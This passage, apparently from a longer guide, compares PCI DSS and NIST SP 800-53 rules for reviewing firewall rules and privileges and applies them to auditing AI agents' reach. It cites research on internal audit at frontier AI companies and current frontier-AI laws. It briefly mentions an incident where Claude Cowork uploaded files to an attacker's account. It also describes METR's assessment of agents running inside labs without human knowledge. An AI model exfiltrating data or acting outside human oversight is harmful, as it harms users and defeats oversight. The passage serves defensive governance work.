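Companies have reviewed their firewalls on fixed dates for years, particularly those that handle payment cards. The standard for card-handling companies is the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS. Version 4.0.1 was still current when the council's *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026) invited feedback on it in June and July.

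According to WithPCI, a site that reproduces the standard, companies must identify and approve every service, protocol and port they allow, and define a business need for each. WithPCI's *1.2.7 Configurations of NSCs are reviewed at least once every six months* covers firewalls and similar controls, and aims to ensure that only authorised connections with a current business justification remain. WithPCI's *A3.4.1 User accounts and access privileges to in-scope system components are reviewed*, from an appendix to the standard, sets the same six-month interval for reviewing accounts.

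The closest equivalents in NIST's SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, leave the interval to each organisation:

| Subject | PCI DSS 4.0.1 | NIST SP 800-53 |
|---|---|---|
| Review of network rules | At least every six months | At an interval the organisation sets; it removes exceptions that no longer have an explicit need |
| Boundary protection | Approval and a business need for every allowed service, protocol and port | Block by default and allow by exception; document each exception's need and duration |
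| Privileges | Review at least every six months, under the appendix | Review at an interval the organisation sets, then reassign or remove what isn't needed |

PCI DSS is easier to check, because an auditor can compare two dates. NIST's catalogue applies to more kinds of system and requires a company to state how long it needs each exception, but the company could choose a long interval between reviews and still comply. The invented company's 90-day reviews are stricter than PCI DSS's six-month rule.

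Both standards are weaker on what an agent can do at an approved address. A reviewer who checked only the service, protocol and port would have approved the rule that let Claude Cowork upload files to an attacker's account. Neither standard requires a count of high-risk grants or the share that one person approved.

PCI DSS also separates doing a review from checking that it happened. The guidance that Securitm reproduces describes checking at least every three months that the six-monthly firewall reviews took place on schedule. The person making this check doesn't repeat the review. Similarly, in a company with many agents, service owners could review their own grants while an independent auditor confirms the dates and tests a sample.

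### Who should audit, and whether the law requires it

The auditor must not have requested or approved the grants being audited, or report to anyone who did. This rules out Brandt and Reuter. In a company this small, an engineer from an unrelated team could do the audit if they report the results directly to the directors.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare audits run by employees, by an outside firm, and by an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. Employees can see sensitive systems with less risk of a leak, but they may be less independent. The third option suits a reach audit well because a complete map of an organisation's network routes would also be useful to an attacker. An insider can hold the full map and give the outside specialist temporary, read-only access to a sample.

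Gomez and colleagues consider audit cycles from yearly to continuous. They cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so a yearly audit could miss three model changes. Scripts can recalculate the seven measures every day with little effort. People need to check less often whether the approvals make sense.

A contract for an outside audit of an agent's reach should specify which logs and settings the auditor will see, who receives the findings, and whether the company can stop the audit without telling anyone. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) illustrates why these terms matter. It assessed the risk that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge. METR received a wide range of private information, and the companies had no right to approve the final report. But they could withdraw silently before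 approving any disclosure, and could remove private details. METR also admits that its need for good relations with the companies influenced some of its judgements, including which redactions it contested.

Current frontier-AI laws don't appear to require counts like these. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest, requiring signatories to assign responsibility for checking their management of systemic risks and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues note that it doesn't specify who does the checking. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, focus on published safety frameworks and incident reports. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. If a developer's framework promises to limit what its agents can contact, those auditors may well ask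 for such figures.

These rules target companies that develop the most capable models. A company that only uses agents, like the invented one, is more likely to get the question from a customer, an insurer or a payment-card assessor.
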